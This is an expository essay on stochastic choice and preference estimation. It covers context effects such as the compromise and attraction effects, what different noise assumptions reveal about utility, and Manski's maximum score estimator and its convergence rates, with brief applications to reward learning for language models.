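Replacing Gumbel errors with normal ones doesn't help. If the errors are independent and follow the same distribution, three options of equal utility must each get a third, whatever that distribution is. McFadden extends the objection to every model in which the probabilities depend only on the utilities of the options and not on how similar they are. One remedy is to let the errors of similar options be correlated. EPFL's *Nested logit models* instead puts the buses in a group and estimates from data a parameter between 0 and 1 for how distinct they are. When the parameter is 1, each option still gets a third.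 As it approaches 0, the car's share rises to a half and each bus's share falls to a quarter. The analyst has to decide in advance which options belong together, which is easy for buses but much harder for options such as essays.

### Whether people choose this way

Gambling experiments by Alós-Ferrer and colleagues confirmed that people make fewer errors when options differ more in value. But this fits any curve in which accuracy rises with that difference, so it doesn't favour the logistic curve in particular.

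Independence of irrelevant alternatives has much less support. *A robust Bayesian test for identifying context effects in multiattribute decision-making* (Katsimpokis, Fontanesi and Rieskamp, 2022) describes the three violations that psychologists have studied most. In the similarity effect, a new option takes more choices from the option it resembles than from the other, as the blue bus does. In the compromise effect, a new extreme option makes the option now in the middle more popular. In the attraction effect, a new option makes a similar but better existing option more popular.

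*Deviations of rational choice* gives approximate figures for a compromise experiment by Tversky and Simonson. One group chose between a cheap basic camera and a mid-range one, and split about evenly. A second group could also choose an expensive, high-quality camera. About half of them chose the mid-range camera, and about a quarter chose each of the others. Under Luce's rule, adding the expensive camera would have left the odds between the other two even, but they shifted to about 2 to 1 in favor of the mid-range camera.

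Because these were two groups of people, differences in taste could in principle explain the result without any errors. But for the basic camera to win half the choices in the first group, nearly everyone whose favourite was the expensive camera would have to prefer the basic camera to the mid-range one, which would be strange.

The attraction effect is a more serious problem because it can violate a weaker condition, regularity, which requires only that adding an option not raise the probability of choosing an existing one. Any model in which people pick the option with the highest perceived utility satisfies regularity, provided the new option doesn't alter how they perceive the old ones. An option that seems best of three also seems better than each of the other two. Correlated errors and differences in taste therefore cannot explain a violation. According to *The attraction effect in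 perceptual decision-making*, Luce had noted that regularity was the only such condition that no data had yet violated. Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, then reported violations after adding decoys that were clearly inferior to one existing option but not to the other.

A decoy can have this effect even if almost nobody chooses it. *Gaze-dependent evidence accumulation predicts multi-alternative risky choice behaviour* reports an experiment with lotteries in which participants picked the inferior decoy in only 2% of trials, yet it shifted their choices between the other two lotteries. The compromise effect was weaker in the same experiment, although participants chose the extreme lottery in 27% of the trials that tested for it.

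The size of these effects is less certain than their existence. Katsimpokis and colleagues found that a common way of measuring them is biased. In their example, car A costs $25,000 and gets 35 miles per gallon, while car B costs $20,000 and gets 30. Adding a third car at $30,000 and 40 miles per gallon makes A the compromise, while adding one at $15,000 and 25 miles per gallon instead makes B the compromise. Suppose someone chooses A 30 times and B 20 times when A is the compromise, and A 15 times and B 10 times when B is. A's share is 60% both times, so there is no compromise effect. But when the two sets are pooled, the person chose the compromise car 40 times out of 75, or 53%, which looks like a small effect. When Katsimpokis and colleagues reanalysed five published studies with a measure that avoids this bias, some of the evidence no longer matched the original reports. The attraction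 effect also seems to depend on how experimenters present the options. It is common when people compare numbers in a table, but typically doesn't appear when they taste a drink or judge a hotel room from a photograph.

De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities with a Human-like Model*, tested how much context matters for prediction. They compared the Boltzmann formula with models that allow for context on four sets of human choices, and scored each model by how improbable it made choices not used to fit it. The best context-sensitive model improved the score by 6.5% for hotels, 4.5% for voting districts, 4.4% for rental properties and 1.7% for cars. Researchers had designed the hotel and property questions to produce context effects, so gains are likely to be smaller in ordinary data. Differences in taste between people cannot explain the property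 improvement, because each participant answered many questions and the models were fitted to each participant separately.

In the main model that De Peuter and colleagues use, context effects can arise even though people have stable preferences. These effects therefore don't justify some researchers' conclusion that people have no stable preferences. If that conclusion were right, there would be little for an analyst to infer. In the model, a person has a fixed utility for each option but perceives it only roughly, and also compares the options roughly on each attribute. The person then picks the option with the highest expected utility given all these impressions. For example, a trip to London with free coffee is clearly better than the same trip without it, and this comparison is some evidence that the trip with coffee is good. Adding the trip without coffee can therefore make the one with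 coffee more popular relative to a trip to Paris, even though the person's preferences have not changed.

All three context effects need a third option, so they are evidence against Luce's rule and Boltzmann rationality for larger sets, but not against the Bradley-Terry formula when people only ever see two options. But the formula also did poorly on the voting-district data, which consist entirely of pairs. De Peuter and colleagues inferred utilities from participants' judgments of which of two districts was more compact, then compared them with rankings of districts collected separately. The utilities from the Bradley-Terry model agreed with the rankings on roughly 58% of pairs, compared with about 81% for those from their own model. There were only six sets of rankings, and the researchers also gave their own model prior information about its parameters, so the noise formula may not explain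 the whole gap.

### When the shape of the curve is unknown

An analyst may accept that errors depend on the difference in utility but have no reason to assume a logistic curve. A model with an unknown link function assumes that the probability of picking x over y is F(u(x) − u(y)), where F is the same increasing curve for every pair. The probabilities of picking x and picking y must add up to 1, so F(−d) = 1 − F(d) and F(0) = 1/2. Independent errors produce such a curve if they all come from the same distribution and can take any value, whatever the distribution's shape. McFadden defines a version for several options, in which the probability of choosing one depends on the differences between its utility and the utility of each other option.

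The unknown-link model allows 73%, 73% and 88% for the three pairs in the table, and also 73%, 73% and 80%. But it requires equal differences in utility to produce equal error rates, so it cannot describe the inmates who judged rectangles more accurately when the shapes were similar. It also relates the choice rates of pairs that have no option in common. If a person picks A over B 80% of the time and C over D 60% of the time, then u(A) − u(B) is larger than u(C) − u(D). Rearranging shows that u(A) − u(C) is larger than u(B) − u(D), so the person must pick A over C more often than B over D. An experimenter can check this without knowing the curve.

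The next table orders the models from the weakest assumption to the strongest. The right-hand column shows what each model implies about the choice between A and C if a person picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 70% of the time.

| Assumption | How often the person picks A over C |
|---|---|
| Bounded accuracy with transitive preferences | More than 50% |
| Choice depends on the utility difference divided by a difficulty that behaves like a distance | At least 70% |
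| Choice depends only on the two utilities | More than 70% |
| Unknown link function | More than 70%, and the same figure for any other three options with the same two 70% steps |
| Thurstone's normal model | 85.3% |
| Bradley-Terry model | 84.5% |
| Luce's rule or Boltzmann rationality | 84.5%, and from all three options the person picks A 62%, B 27% and C 11% of the time |

Each assumption in the table implies all those above it, except that the Bradley-Terry model and Luce's rule do not imply Thurstone's. The constant-error chooser satisfies the first two assumptions but not the third, because their accuracy doesn't rise when two steps combine into a larger one. A population can satisfy none of them even if every member is a Boltzmann chooser. Indiana University's *Random Utility Models* notes that mixing such choosers can violate even weak stochastic transitivity, so that most choices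 favour A over B, B over C and C over A.

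## What each assumption can reveal

Suppose an analyst knows the exact choice probability for every pair of options in a study. If the analyst still can't determine something about the preferences, the assumption about mistakes is too weak. Weak assumptions reveal only the order of the options, while stronger ones also reveal how far apart they are.

### Bounded accuracy fixes the order and nothing more

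Under bounded accuracy and the rule for ties, the person must prefer whichever option they choose more often, as in the example of 70 choices in 100. The analyst can therefore order every pair they have asked about. For other pairs the analyst has to rely on transitivity, which only sometimes determines the order. For example, if the person prefers A to both B and C, transitivity doesn't determine whether they prefer B or C.

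If we assume only that choices are more accurate than a coin flip, no amount of data shows how much better A is than B. If a utility function u fits the choices, so does v = g(u) for any strictly increasing function g, because g keeps the options in the same order and can change only the size of the gaps between them.

1. Since g is increasing, v(x) is greater than v(y) exactly when u(x) is greater than u(y). The two functions rank the options identically.
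2. Under u, the person picks x when u(x) − u(y) + e is positive, where the error e has a median of zero. For each pair without a tie, let k be (v(x) − v(y))/(u(x) − u(y)), which is positive by step 1.
3. Now imagine a second person with utility v whose error on that pair is k × e. This error also has a median of zero.
4. The second person perceives v(x) − v(y) + k × e, which equals k × (u(x) − u(y) + e). This always has the same sign as what the first person perceives, so the two people make the same choice every time.

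The earlier Boltzmann chooser had beta equal to 1 and utilities of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C. Someone with utilities of 100, 1 and 0 would choose with the same probabilities if their errors were 99 times as large on A and B, 50 times as large on A and C, and the same size on B and C. Bounded accuracy lets errors differ between pairs in this way, so the analyst can't tell whether A is slightly or much better than B. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, makes the same point about rewards for language models. If we know only that the errors have a median of zero, any reward function that ranks answers the same way as the true one fits the data equally well.

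A stronger assumption, that choice probabilities depend only on the two utilities, makes the order easier to find. Ryan (2019), in *Stochastic EU*, explains that the analyst can then pick any one option as a yardstick and rank the others by how often the person picks them over it. If X beats the yardstick 80% of the time and Y beats it 65% of the time, the person prefers X to Y. Under bounded accuracy alone, these figures show only that X and Y are both better than the yardstick, since Y might be better than X but harder to compare with the yardstick. Even with the stronger assumption, the analyst can't learn how intense the preferences are, because it doesn't specify how two utilities produce a probability. The analyst can change the gaps between utilities, keeping their order, and adjust the rule to give the same probabilities.

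### What a common curve adds

Now suppose that accuracy increases with the difference in utility, following the same curve for every pair. Equal choice probabilities then mean equal differences in utility, even if the analyst doesn't know the curve's shape, and that is enough to build a scale.

A person who likes sweet lemonade might pick a glass with 30 grams of sugar over one with 20 grams 70% of the time. The analyst then looks for a glass that the person picks over the 30-gram one 70% of the time, and finds that it has 45 grams. Going from 20 to 30 grams is therefore worth as much to this person as going from 30 to 45. If the 20-gram glass has a utility of 0 and the 30-gram glass a utility of 1, the 45-gram glass has a utility of 2. To find a utility of one half, the analyst looks for a glass that the person picks over the 20-gram one as often as they pick the 30-gram one over that glass.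 Repeating these steps lets the analyst place every glass on the scale as precisely as needed. The analyst can then also find the curve that relates differences in utility to how often the person picks the better glass. It is at 70% for a difference of 1, and its value for a difference of 2 is how often the person picks 45 grams over 20.

Gérard Debreu's 1958 paper *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility* gave conditions under which such a scale exists, and Ryan (2015) sets them out in *Binary Choice Probabilities on Mixture Sets*. One is the requirement on four options already used to test the unknown-link model: A beats B at least as often as C beats D exactly when A beats C at least as often as B beats D. The other, called solvability, requires that if A beats B at least 70% of the time and beats C at most 70% of the time, there is some option that A beats exactly 70% of the time. The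 same must hold for every other percentage strictly between 0 and 100. A scale can exist without solvability, but Ryan notes that Scott showed in 1964 that the requirement on four options alone does not guarantee one.

Such a scale is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. Suppose u and v both fit the data, each with its own increasing curve. Two pairs with the same difference in u have the same choice probability, so they also have the same difference in v. Some increasing function m therefore converts differences in u into differences in v. If A is better than B by s in u, and B is better than C by t, then A is better than C by s + t. Differences in v must add up in the same way, so m(s + t) = m(s) + m(t), which is Cauchy's functional equation. It implies m(2s) = 2m(s), m(s/2) = m(s)/2, and so on for every fraction. Because m is increasing, it must then be proportional everywhere,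 so differences in v are differences in u multiplied by a constant.

Kallus uses this argument to prove that developers can learn what they need about rewards even when the curve is unknown. His theorem requires sufficiently varied reward differences and at least three possible answers to a prompt, because with only two there are no differences to add. Raters compare answers to the same prompt, so the zero of the scale can differ from prompt to prompt. The unit is the same for all prompts because the curve is the same. The data can therefore show that a good answer improves on a bad one by more for one prompt than for another, but not which prompt has the better answers overall.

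When the curve is unknown, choices among few options reveal much less. Suppose there are three options, and A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 80% and A beats C 90%. The difference between B and C is then larger than that between A and B, but it could be 1% larger or a hundred times as large.

The curve also has to keep rising. Ryan gives an example in which accuracy stops rising once it reaches 75%. A person could then pick A over B 60% of the time and still pick each of them over C 75% of the time, so the comparisons with C would not show that A is better than B. The same problem arises when accuracy reaches 100%. If someone always picks £20 over £10 and always picks £1,000 over £10, the analyst can't tell from these choices which difference matters more.

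### A known curve needs fewer options

If the analyst also knows that the curve is logistic, they do not need a rich supply of options. The log-odds of each choice directly give the difference in utility between the two options, so the analyst needs only enough comparisons to link all the options in a chain.

But the relative sizes of these differences depend on the formula. In the earlier example of one pair that split 70 to 30 and another that split 90 to 10, the logistic curve made the second difference 2.6 times the first. The ratio is 2.4 on the normal curve and 4.2 if the errors follow a Cauchy distribution, in which very large errors are much more common. All three curves fit choices from these two pairs perfectly. With many more options, the analyst could build a scale like the one for lemonade and discover the right curve, but then they wouldn't need to assume a formula.

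Even a known curve and unlimited data can't separate beta from the scale of utility, because doubling beta has the same effect on choices as doubling every utility. If one person picks tea over coffee 90% of the time and another 70% of the time, the first may prefer tea more strongly or may choose more carefully. Kallus observes that when the curve is unknown, beta can be treated as part of it, because stretching the utilities and compressing the curve to match leaves every choice probability the same.

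The sign of beta is also an assumption, and analysts always take it to be positive. Someone with a beta of −1, who picks the worse option more often than the better one, makes the same choices as someone with a beta of 1 and the opposite preferences. With only two options, assuming a positive beta amounts to assuming bounded accuracy, so users of the Bradley-Terry model rely on bounded accuracy to know which end of their scale is better.

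### Getting intensity from trade-offs

An analyst who doesn't trust any model of the noise can still learn how strong a person's preferences are by assuming more about utility instead. Suppose jobs differ only in monthly pay and hours of commuting, and a job's utility is a weighted sum of the two. The analyst offers pairs in which the better-paid job requires 10 more hours of commuting a month. If the person usually takes the better-paid job when it pays over £200 more, and usually turns it down when it pays less than that, an extra hour of commuting is as bad for this person as losing £20. The analyst has used only the majority choice on each pair, not the size of the majority. The result is still cardinal, because it implies that a job that pays £300 more and requires 5 more hours of commuting is better by the equivalent of £200.

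Manski showed in 1985 when this works for any number of features. His conditions, as Rosen and Ura describe them, concern the differences in features between the two options. First, no difference can be a fixed combination of the others. This rank condition would fail if every extra hour of commuting came with exactly £15 of extra pay. Second, the difference in at least one feature must vary continuously over the whole number line, whatever the other differences are. If the person also cares about that feature, the majority choices determine all the weights up to a common scale.

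To see why, suppose the true cost of commuting is £20 an hour and someone proposes £25. The two figures imply different preferences only when the better-paid job offers between £20 and £25 for each extra hour of commuting. In those pairs, the person takes the better-paid job more than half the time, which would be impossible if the cost were £25 and bounded accuracy held. When pay varies continuously and without limit, for every wrong figure, however close to the right one, some pairs will rule it out.

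The method cannot determine the weights precisely when no options lie near indifference. If every job on offer pays either less than £10 or more than £40 for each extra hour of commuting, any cost between £10 and £40 per hour fits the choices, and more pairs of the same kind would not help. Pairs close to a tie determine the weights, but they also take the most data to settle.

It usually fails too when every feature takes only a few values, such as an income band or a level of education. Khan, Komarova and Nekipelov (2022), in *On Optimal Set Estimation for Partially Identified Binary Choice Models*, analyse the simplest case, with a single yes-or-no feature. Imagine a commuter who either takes the bus or walks. Let α be the utility of the bus minus the utility of walking on a dry day, and measure utility in units such that rain adds 1 to this difference. Suppose the commuter takes the bus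 on 30% of dry days and 60% of rainy days. What this shows about α depends on the assumption:

- Under bounded accuracy, α is below 0 and α + 1 is above 0, so α could be anywhere between −1 and 0. The answer would be the same if the figures were 1% and 99%.
- With an unknown common curve, α must be between −1 and −0.5. The commuter walks on 70% of dry days, which is a larger majority than the 60% for the bus on rainy days, so the preference for walking when it is dry must be stronger than the preference for the bus when it rains.
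- With a logistic curve, α is −0.68.

Even with discrete features, choices sometimes fix a weight exactly. If the commuter took the bus on precisely half of dry days, α would have to be 0. In *Random Set Quantile Estimation of Partially Identified Discrete Response Models* (2022), the same three economists show that, when all features are discrete, the true weights determine whether unlimited data would fix the weights exactly or only narrow them to a range. They argue that exact ties like the commuter's are common enough in applied work to matter. But no real sample can confirm an exact tie, so the exact answer is of little use without an independent reason to believe the tie exists.

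Lotteries can supply the continuous feature that ordinary options lack. According to expected utility theory, the utility of a lottery is the average of the utilities of its prizes, weighted by their probabilities. The analyst can assign £0 a utility of 0 and £100 a utility of 1, then offer a person a choice between £40 for certain and a chance p of winning £100. If the person usually takes the £40 when p is below 0.6 and usually gambles when p is above 0.6, then £40 has a utility of 0.6. The analyst can set p anywhere between 0 and 1, and the switch must happen within that range, so the feature doesn't need to vary without limit.

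Chambers and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. They warn that theoretical uniqueness isn't enough, because a series of utility functions can fit larger and larger sets of choices and still converge to the wrong function. This problem doesn't arise when the prizes are money and the person always prefers more of it. In that case, an experiment that reveals the preferences of someone who follows expected utility theory also reveals their utility for money and how likely they think each outcome is.

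People may not follow expected utility theory, and researchers have usually interpreted the experimental evidence as showing that they don't. Ryan describes a study by Schmidt and Neugebauer (2007) that suggests many of the apparent violations may be errors. They gave 24 people the same 28 lottery choices, designed to provide many opportunities to violate the theory, on three consecutive days. Most of the violations came from people who had also changed their answers to the relevant questions from one day to the next. Other studies have found evidence against this explanation. An analyst who infers utility from lotteries therefore doesn't need a formula for the noise, but does rely on a disputed theory of how people value risk.

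Sequences of actions can also reveal intensity, because their rewards add up. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) considers a person who compares stretches of an AI system's behaviour and judges each by how they imagine it would continue. The paper assumes that some reward function describes the person's preferences between lotteries over endless sequences. It proves that if a reward function, combined with an estimate of what the future is worth, reproduces the person's ranking of the stretches, then that reward function also ranks the lotteries correctly. This holds even if the person's ideas about the future are wrong. The ranking is purely ordinal, but it covers stretches of every length, so it shows how many steps of one kind make up for a step of another, much as choices between jobs show how much pay makes up for an hour of commuting.

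### Decisions that need only the order

Picking the best of several options that a person has already compared requires knowing only how they rank. This is enough for a shop that stocks the more popular of two jams, or for a program that generates ten answers and shows the user the best one, provided the ranking covers all ten.

Order is not enough for most decisions under risk. Suppose a travel agent books trips for a client on the way to a wedding. The client prefers arriving on time to arriving an hour late, and prefers arriving late to missing the wedding. A slow train would certainly arrive an hour late. A tight connection has a 50% chance of arriving on time and a 50% chance of missing the wedding. Two utility functions agree with the client's ranking but recommend different trips:

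| | First utility function | Second utility function |
|---|---|---|
| On time | 10 | 10 |
| An hour late | 6 | 4 |
| Missing the wedding | 0 | 0 |
| Slow train | 6 | 4 |
| Tight connection (average) | 5 | 5 |
| Recommended trip | Slow train | Tight connection |

With the first function, the connection is worth the risk only if its chance of success is above 60%, while with the second the threshold is 40%. If the agent knows only the ranking, the threshold could be anywhere between 0% and 100%, and choices between guaranteed outcomes will never narrow it down. The ranking is still enough to settle some risky decisions. If a second connection has a 60% chance of arriving on time, and failure again means missing the wedding, it is better than the first under every utility function that fits the ranking.

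Training a language model on a learned reward also requires intensity. Developers usually want the model to earn a high reward while staying close to a reference model, typically the version from before this stage of training, because moving too far can damage other abilities. Under the most common measure of distance, the best compromise multiplies the reference model's probability of each answer by e^(r/λ), where r is the reward and λ is the strength of the penalty for distance, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to give each of three answers and λ is 1. With rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the trained model gives the answers 67%, 24% and 9% of the time. With rewards of 2, 1.9 and 0, which have the same order, the percentages are 49%, 44% and 7%.

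Kallus considers developers who instead set a limit on the average distance from the reference model. Doubling every reward then doesn't change which model is best within the limit, and neither does adding a constant to the rewards of all the answers to one prompt. An unknown common curve therefore reveals the rewards as precisely as the developers need. Bounded accuracy is not enough, even if every prompt has only two possible answers, because the developers have to divide a limited amount of change among the prompts. The order of the answers doesn't show whether one prompt's better answer prevents a serious injury or just reads more smoothly.

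When developers fix λ instead, the scale of the rewards matters too. Doubling the rewards of 2, 1 and 0 would raise the top answer's share from 67% to 87%. But choice data can't separate the scale from beta. If two groups of raters have the same utilities but one group is more careless, a Bradley-Terry model fitted to the careless group's choices will produce smaller rewards, and a language model trained on them with the same λ will stay closer to the reference model. Developers may want it to stay closer, but it does so here because the raters were careless, not because the answers differ less in quality.

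### Does choice frequency measure intensity?

Inferring how strongly people prefer an option from how often they choose it requires equal frequencies to mean equal differences in utility. Critics object that frequency also depends on how easy two options are to compare. Suppose a traveller picks a trip to Paris over a trip to London 70% of the time, and picks the Paris trip with a £1 voucher over the same trip without it 99.9% of the time. The log-odds are 0.85 and 6.9, so on the logistic curve the voucher makes about eight times as much difference to utility as the choice of city. Ryan calls this kind of failure a major limitation of models based on utility differences. When one option is plainly at least as good in every respect and better in some, people hardly ever choose the other, however small the difference.

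*Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) proposes that the ease of comparing two options depends on their difference in value divided by their dissimilarity, which can be illustrated as the sum of the advantages on both sides. If one job is better than another by 5 units for its pay and worse by 4 for its commute, the difference in value is 1 and the dissimilarity is 9. If it is better by 1 unit for its pay and the commutes are the same, the difference and the dissimilarity are both 1, so the person will choose much more reliably. Doubling the advantages in the first case to 10 and 8 doubles the difference in value, but the ratio is still 1 to 9, so the person errs just as often. Bounded accuracy holds in all three cases, because the person still chooses the better job more than half the time.

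If difficulty can vary freely between pairs, no number of choices will separate it from intensity. Suppose a Boltzmann chooser has utilities of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C. A second person has utilities of 3, 1 and 0, and their accuracy follows the same formula, except that each difference in utility is divided by the pair's difficulty. If the difficulties are 2 for A and B, 1 for B and C, and 1.5 for A and C, the two have the same choice probabilities. Yet for the first, A is better than B by as much as B is better than C, and for the second by twice as much. These difficulties even satisfy He and Natenzon's restriction, since no pair is harder than the other two added together.

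Defenders of parametric models can reply that the fault lies in a particular formula, and that a better one would include difficulty. Economists already use some formulas that do. He and Natenzon show that their class of models contains the nested logit from the bus example and a version of Thurstone's model with correlated errors. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* goes further by calculating difficulty from the features of the options, with separate measures for lotteries, payments at different dates and options with several attributes. Once the features determine the difficulty of each pair, an analyst can no longer adjust it to fit whatever utilities they choose. Ryan reports that the economist John Hey defended expected utility theory in a similar way in 1995, suggesting that the theory plus appropriately specified noise explains experiments on risky choice better than more elaborate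 theories do.

This reply is convincing when researchers can list the relevant features and check the measure of difficulty against new choices. It is much weaker for comparing two essays or two chatbot answers, because nobody has such a list. How often people choose one option may still be a fair guide to how strongly they prefer it when the pairs are similarly difficult to compare, as with glasses of lemonade that differ only in sugar. But the critics are right about comparisons across very different kinds of pairs, which are common in large reward datasets.

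Lotteries can test whether choice frequency measures the intensity of preference that matters for decisions under risk. Suppose a person picks A over B more often than C over D, and we then replace each option with a coin flip between that option and a fixed prize. According to expected utility theory, this halves both differences in utility, so if frequency depends only on those differences, the first pair should still show the larger majority. Ryan describes this condition, from Dagsvik (2008), as part of a set that guarantees a single utility function can explain both a person's attitude to risk and how often they choose each option. If the majorities reverse, at least one of the two assumptions, expected utility or frequency depending only on utility differences, is wrong for that person. An analyst advising them on gambles would then do better to ask about gambles directly than to infer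 their preferences from how consistently they choose between outcomes that involve no risk.

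## Estimating preferences without a noise formula

Bounded accuracy is enough to determine which of two options a person prefers if the analyst can observe unlimited choices. When the number of choices is limited, some majorities will favor the less preferred option by chance, so the analyst also has to work out how many choices are enough.

### Majority vote on one pair

The simplest method is to offer the same pair repeatedly and go with the majority. Suppose the person picks the better option with probability 1/2 + γ each time, where γ is the margin, and the errors are independent. The majority is wrong only if the share of correct choices falls short of its expected value by at least γ. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far averages stray from their expected values, puts the probability of this at no more than e^(−2nγ²) after n choices. Setting this equal to an acceptable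 failure probability δ and solving for n gives

n = ln(1/δ) / (2γ²).

If the analyst accepts a 5% chance of failure, the formula gives about 150 answers for a margin of 0.1 and about 15,000 for a margin of 0.01. This is more than needed, since an exact calculation gives about 65 for the first margin and, as before, 6,800 for the second. In both calculations, a margin ten times smaller takes about a hundred times as many answers.

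A noise formula wouldn't reduce these numbers. For a single pair, the Bradley-Terry model assigns the higher utility to whichever option the person picked more often, so its winner always matches the majority vote.

The analyst usually doesn't know the margin in advance, but can use the same calculation to decide when a majority is convincing. If the analyst collects 150 answers and declares a winner only when one option gets at least 60% of them, the declared winner will be the wrong option at most 5% of the time.

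Asking about every pair separately soon requires many answers. Ten options form 45 pairs. To have a 95% chance of getting all 45 right with a margin of 0.1, the analyst must replace ln(1/δ) with ln(45/δ), which gives about 340 answers per pair and 15,300 in total. Transitivity and a careful choice of questions can reduce the total, but the analyst would still learn nothing about an eleventh option.

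### Maximum score

To learn about options nobody has asked about, the analyst has to assume something about how utility depends on their features. Manski's maximum score estimator (1975) assumes that utility is a weighted sum of features and picks the weights that agree with the most observed choices. Weights w agree with a choice when w · (x − y) is positive, where x lists the features of the chosen option and y those of the rejected one. Mukherjee, Banerjee and Ritov (2019) point out in *Optimal Linear Discriminators For The Discrete Choice Model In Growing Dimensions* that this is a classification problem, in which the analyst looks for the linear rule that mispredicts the fewest choices.

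In the earlier example of two jobs, the better-paid one requires 10 more hours of commuting a month. The analyst wants to know how much extra pay would make up for an hour of commuting for this person. The table shows ten answers, ordered by how much extra pay the better-paid job offers per extra hour.

| Extra pay per hour | £8 | £12 | £15 | £17 | £19 | £22 | £25 | £27 | £31 | £36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
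| Takes the better-paid job | No | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

If an hour costs £20, the person should refuse the five lowest offers and accept the five highest. The answers at £15 and £27 contradict this, so £20 scores 8. A cost of £14 scores 7, because it conflicts with the refusals at £17, £19 and £27. A cost of £29 also scores 7. Every figure between £19 and £22 scores 8 and no figure scores higher, so the estimate is a range.

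A logistic curve fitted to the same ten answers puts the cost at about £21. If the person misreads the £36 offer and refuses it, the maximum score estimate is still £19 to £22, but the logistic estimate rises to about £29. On a steep logistic curve, someone whose cost is £21 would be very unlikely to refuse £36, so the best fit is a flatter curve with a higher cost. Maximum score counts every contradiction equally, however far it is from the threshold. It is more sensitive to mistakes near the threshold. If the person had instead refused the £22 offer, the ranges £22–25 and £27–31 would have tied with a score of 8.

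Counting agreements works under bounded accuracy because the true weights have the highest expected score, whatever the individual margins are. When a candidate set of weights ranks a pair the wrong way, it agrees with the person's choice with probability 1/2 − γ, while the true weights agree with probability 1/2 + γ. The candidate therefore scores 2γ lower on average each time such a pair comes up, and this gap is positive because bounded accuracy makes γ positive for every pair without a tie.

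### Why the error shrinks slowly

Suppose the true cost is £20 an hour and the analyst is considering a figure that is too high by a small amount ε.

1. The two figures disagree only about offers between £20 and £20 + ε. If offers vary continuously, about nε of n choices fall in this range, apart from a constant factor.
2. The person is nearly indifferent to these offers, so the margin is also roughly proportional to ε. The true figure's expected lead in the count is then proportional to nε × ε, or nε².
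3. Luck shifts the lead by about the square root of the number of relevant choices, √(nε).
4. The analyst can reject the wrong figure only when nε² is larger than √(nε), which means that ε must be larger than about n^(−1/3).

Kim and Pollard (1990) proved in *Cube Root Asymptotics* that the error of maximum score shrinks at this rate, n^(−1/3), under standard conditions, so halving the error takes eight times as many choices. With a correct parametric model, the error shrinks like n^(−1/2), and halving it takes four times as many. The parametric model does better because it also uses how often a person picks the option they clearly prefer. If a person usually accepts £30, an analyst who knows the curve can use the frequency of acceptance to estimate the amount at which that person is indifferent. Under bounded accuracy, the analyst can infer only that the cost is below £30.

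A better estimator can't fully make up the difference. *Maximum score and non-smooth M-estimators with multiway dependence* (Chiang and Rafi, 2026) cites Gary Chamberlain's 1986 result that if the analyst assumes only that the errors have a median of zero, no estimator that meets the usual regularity conditions converges at the rate n^(−1/2).

The estimate can be more accurate if we also assume that the distribution of the person's errors varies smoothly. In 1992 Joel Horowitz proposed replacing the all-or-nothing count with a gradual one, in which a choice counts as partial agreement if the candidate weights put the two options close together. The error of this smoothed maximum score estimator shrinks like n^(−h/(2h+1)), where h measures how smooth the distribution is. The rate is n^(−2/5) when h = 2, and it approaches n^(−1/2) without reaching it as h grows.

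*A consistent bootstrap procedure for the maximum score estimator* (Patra, Seijo and Sen, 2018) notes that smoothing requires stronger assumptions and introduces a bias. The usual corrections for this bias work poorly when the spread of the errors varies from pair to pair. That is unfortunate because such variation is a main reason to avoid a noise formula.

Maximum score can also converge much faster if the person is never nearly indifferent. With a fixed minimum margin, the expected lead in step 2 is proportional to nε, and the same reasoning gives an error that shrinks like 1/n. According to *Nonregular and Minimax Estimation of Individualized Thresholds in High Dimension* (2019), the error can shrink faster than n^(−1/2) under a weaker condition, namely that the share of questions within t of even odds shrinks faster than t². *Best Subset Binary Prediction* (2016) gives a related result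 for predicting choices, in which a margin condition can double the exponent in the bound on prediction error. But accuracy normally rises gradually as one option improves, so analysts can't usually count on these faster rates when features such as pay vary continuously.

| Method | Error shrinks like | Choices needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum score, accuracy rising gradually | n^(−1/3) | 8 times as many |
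| Smoothed maximum score, h = 2 | n^(−2/5) | 5.7 times as many |
| Smoothed maximum score, h = 4 | n^(−4/9) | 4.8 times as many |
| Correct parametric model | n^(−1/2) | 4 times as many |
| Maximum score, fixed minimum margin | n^(−1) | Twice as many |

All these rates assume independent choices. Chiang and Rafi study data in which many consumers each decide about the same set of products, so choices by the same consumer or about the same product are related. With 200 consumers and 200 products there are 40,000 choices, but the error of a correctly specified normal model generally shrinks like 1/√200, because one consumer's peculiarities affect 200 choices at once. Chiang and Rafi prove that maximum score can match this rate, partly because the shared influences make the normal model's error shrink more slowly. Their result requires a decision from every consumer about every product. If the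 shared influences don't affect the noise in the choices, the cube-root part of maximum score's error can dominate again.

### How sure the analyst can be

Maximum score also makes it harder to measure how uncertain an estimate is. Its errors don't follow a normal distribution even in large samples, so the usual confidence intervals are wrong. The standard alternative is the bootstrap, in which the analyst draws new samples from the data with replacement and sees how much the estimate varies. According to Patra and colleagues, Abrevaya and Huang showed in 2005 that the bootstrap fails for maximum score. Patra and colleagues' remedy is to fit a smooth function for how the choice probability varies with the features, then simulate new choices from it.

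Rosen and Ura avoid large-sample approximations. If a proposed set of weights is right, the person has at least a 50% chance of picking the option it favours in each choice. The analyst can therefore check whether the person contradicted the proposal more often than fair coin flips would. In the jobs example, a proposed cost of £5 an hour implies that the person should usually accept every offer. The person refused four of the five lowest offers, but 19% of the time coin flips would produce at least four refusals out of five. The evidence against a cost of £40 is equally weak. Ten choices are too few to rule out either figure at the usual 5% level, even though maximum score picks out a range only £3 wide.

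### Searching over whole preferences

Maximum score requires the analyst to describe utility as a weighted sum. Chambers and colleagues drop this requirement in a 2021 *Econometrica* paper. The analyst specifies a class of possible preferences and picks the one that contradicts the smallest share of the observed choices. They call this the Kemeny-minimizing estimator, after a 1959 measure of the distance between rankings.

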